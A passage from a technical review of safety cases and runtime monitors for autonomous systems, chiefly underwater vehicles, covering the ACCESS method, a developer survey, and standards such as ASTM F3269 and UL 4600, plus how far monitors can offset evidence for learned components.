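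The 3% is the least reliable number because it comes from ordinary missions, but the calculation applies it to missions with a fault. A strong current could both overload a thruster and carry the vehicle outside the conditions that the proof covers. If the assumptions failed in 20% of missions with a fault, the sum would be 22%, and the limit would rise to one loss in about 230 missions. A reviewer should therefore ask for recordings from rough conditions before asking for more fault trials.

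### Re-evaluating the case during a mission

Engineers usually finish a safety case before the vehicle starts work, but its assumptions may fail later. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which software re-evaluates parts of the case during operation. Its example is an autonomous underwater vehicle for maintenance work in an enclosed pond, where it could hit something or splash workers and equipment.

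A program called the last response engine passes commands to the AUV's autopilot and can override the operator's instructions when the vehicle is running autonomously. One claim in the safety case is that when this program senses a stationary obstacle close by, it tells the autopilot to enter a cautious mode and slow to 0.1 m/s. Several pieces of evidence support the claim before the mission:

- Automatic queries check that the program's state-machine model contains the right transitions into the cautious mode and the command to slow down.
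- The proof checker Isabelle verifies that the state machine cannot get stuck.
- A spreadsheet lists the failure rates of parts in the obstacle sensor's power supply. In the published extract, safety-related parts fail 129 times per billion hours, and 8.5 of those failures would be dangerous and escape the safety mechanisms. The resulting score is 1 − 8.5/129, or 93%, against a target of 90%.

If an engineer changes the model or the spreadsheet, the software repeats these checks and marks any claim that is no longer supported. The published argument was incomplete because there was no evidence yet for the claim that the AUV's actual software matches the model.

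At runtime, the software checks the claim that the obstacle sensor's readings are within their specified range. Every 50 milliseconds, it checks that the obstacle's north–south and east–west distances are between −50 and 50, its depth is between −10 and 0, and its velocity in each direction is between −5 and 5. The units are presumably metres and metres per second. If any value is out of range, the check fails and the part of the safety case that depends on it becomes invalid. The check is only advisory, so the vehicle's own software has to read the result and decide whether to enter a safe state, such as a complete stop.

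The published rule has a serious gap because it can pass without current sensor data. Before the first reading arrives, the stored distances, depth and velocities are all zero, which is within every range, so the check passes. Each reading has a time stamp, but the rule does not check it, so it would also pass if a sensor stopped transmitting after a normal reading. Engineers could fix this by rejecting old readings, but the rule would still not detect an obstacle that the sensor had missed.

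Wei and colleagues tested the live check only with simulated data, because the AUV was not ready for operational trials. A later passage seems to contradict this, describing the vehicle as deployed in a realistic environment. They report no detection or false-alarm rates for the check. In a separate speed test, evaluating a set of models with 109 elements took 0.1 seconds, twice the 50-millisecond interval, and the largest set from their own systems took 4.1 seconds. A vehicle would therefore have to limit re-evaluation to the few claims that depend on live data.

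Three engineers were timed building a safety case for a power supply, each with a different method. On the steps that all three completed, the engineer working by hand took 505 minutes, the one using general modelling tools took 185, and the one using the ACCESS software took 83. With one person per method, the differences could partly reflect the people, but the sixfold gap between working by hand and using ACCESS is large enough to suggest that the software helps.

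*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) attaches probabilities to claims, whereas a range check gives only a yes or no. For a taxiing aircraft, it links the claim that the aircraft follows the centreline to the claim that it stays within a set distance of the line, and links that second claim to the accuracy of the neural network that estimates the distance. Suppose the limit is 5 metres, the network's estimate is 2 metres, and its errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, the chance that the aircraft is beyond the limit is about 2%. If unfamiliar weather raises the standard deviation to 3 metres, the chance rises to about 17%, and the claim may no longer be acceptable even though the estimate is still 2 metres. ReSonAte's updated risk figures could support a claim in the same way.

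### How practitioners monitor autonomous systems

Simple range checks are also common in practice. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, surveyed developers about systems with autonomous functions. The question about monitoring was answered by 34 respondents, who could choose several answers. The most common methods were checking the values and ranges of variables (29%), requirements (21%), and whether commanded actions had the intended effect (16%).

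Respondents also reported what happens when an autonomous component breaks a rule or makes an error:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
| Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Take an autonomous action | 16% |
| Respond autonomously and adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

The published text describes these as percentages of respondents, but they are probably percentages of all answers, because they add up to nearly 100% even though people could choose several. Half of the answers depend on a human operator, which an AUV does not have when it is out of contact.

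Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also collected the survey answers between April and June 2019, so the data are older than the publication date suggests. Only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning, and 40% of respondents worked in the space industry. Just 24% of the systems had gone through certification, based on 41 responses to that question. The results are a useful baseline but provide little evidence of how developers monitor learned components today, and the researchers are repeating the survey.

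### Standards and binding rules

Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. During its recalls, for example, Waymo had to deal with a federal safety regulator and a state permit authority, whose powers do not depend on the voluntary standards below.

The closest match to the monitors described here is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving before flight that a complex function is safe. To comply with it, designers need an input checker, a monitor, a switch and at least one fallback, and ASTM sets requirements for how they work together:

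- The input checker has to remove or mark invalid data and test all data for consistency before the monitor or fallback uses them.
- Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor input and the end of the recovery.
- They have to detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and fallback themselves.
- They may use the system only where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the vehicle safe.

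For an AUV, the last requirement means that a monitor tested down to 100 metres and a fallback tested in currents up to 0.5 m/s together cover only dives within both limits.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the reasoning behind the current version of ASTM F3269. The standard is not a rule, despite the FAA's involvement, and ASTM notes that when it wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with the functions it covers. The runway monitor developed by He and colleagues is modelled on F3269, but they left a version suitable for certification to future work.

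UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it covers the validation of machine-learning functions but does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe any technology. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), has long lists of prompts for light road vehicles. Many of these prompts also suit other autonomous systems, though UL did not specifically try to cover them. A developer of autonomous underwater vehicles could start with these lists and add hazards such as fishing nets and lost acoustic contact. For cars, Mudunuri's *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which also calls for monitoring after deployment.

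ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs and other causes. Serbia's standards institute has listed the document since February 2026 at stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have published concept papers and roadmaps for learned components in aircraft, while a joint process standard from the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find that these documents and related research agree on an independent monitor, hard limits and human oversight. They also claim that aviation guidance "now requires this pattern", which overstates the status of concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard. Their company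 has an interest in the claim because it builds a system that follows the pattern.

The rules for autonomous ships are at an earlier stage. As of 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, followed by a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032.

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary; active since 2021 | Mainly uncrewed aircraft |
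| UL 4600 | Voluntary; third edition, March 2023 | Mainly autonomous road vehicles, including trucks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary; first edition, December 2024; due for revision | Series-production road vehicles |
| EASA and FAA papers | Guidance, not binding rules | Aircraft |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | In development | Aircraft |
| IMO code | Voluntary version first, mandatory version planned | Cargo ships |

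None of these documents specifically covers small AUVs. National laws, ports and site owners may still impose conditions, so an operator has to check the rules for each location. A safety case can be useful even where no rule requires one. Wei and colleagues report that the developers of the pond AUV needed a structured case to explain their evidence to non-specialists, and that one partner, the UK's National Oceanography Centre, contributes to a regulatory working group on marine autonomous systems.

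### Whether a monitor can reduce the assurance a learned component needs

If a monitor catches most of a learned component's dangerous failures, engineers may be able to accept weaker evidence about the component. The possible saving is large. Suppose an AUV may enter a dangerous situation at most once in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating this for the learned component alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. With a monitor that misses at most 1% of these failures, the component may fail dangerously once in 100 hours. Engineers could demonstrate that with about 300 failure-free hours, and the monitor's miss rate with 300 dangerous cases that it detects. (The two results together give at least 90% confidence.)

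This calculation works when the monitor's failures are independent of the component's. ASTM gives an example in which the unverified "component" is a human pilot. Some US Air Force F-16s have a system that lets the pilot fly until a crash into the ground is imminent, then hands control to an autopilot that steers the aircraft away. A disoriented or unconscious pilot does not corrupt the measurements that the system uses.

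An AUV's monitor is often less independent because it uses the same sonar as the component it supervises. Suppose 5% of the component's dangerous failures happen in murky water that also blinds the monitor, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest. It then misses about 6% of all dangerous failures, and the AUV enters a dangerous situation about once in 1,700 hours instead of once in 10,000. Even if the monitor caught every failure outside murky water, the rate would still be once in 2,000 hours. The 300 test cases would reveal the problem only if they included murky water in realistic proportions.

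Shared assumptions cause the same problem even without shared hardware. Grosvenor and colleagues cite research on digital control systems in the nuclear industry that recommends using different designs to protect against software faults common to identical copies. This is sensible, but it does not protect against fishing nets if both design teams work from a hazard list that omits them.

The ASTM standard allows a monitor to use different methods and inputs from the learned component, but does not require it. Engineers should relax the demands on the learned component only if the monitor uses different inputs, or if tests show that shared inputs rarely cause both the monitor and the component to fail. The standard requires designers to assure the monitor to the level set in the safety assessment. A learned monitor is hard to assure to that level, so engineers should not use one to justify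 less evidence about the learned component.

The learned component also has to be good enough for the mission. If it fails dangerously once every 100 hours on average, the fallback has to intervene in almost 10% of ten-hour missions, even without false alarms. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function.

It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each hazard how much a monitor reduces the evidence needed for a learned component. A pressure sensor and a well-tested ascent procedure could justify accepting weaker evidence that a learned controller will respect the AUV's depth limit. But a monitor that looks for rocks with the same imaging sonar as the learned obstacle detector should barely reduce the evidence needed for that detector.
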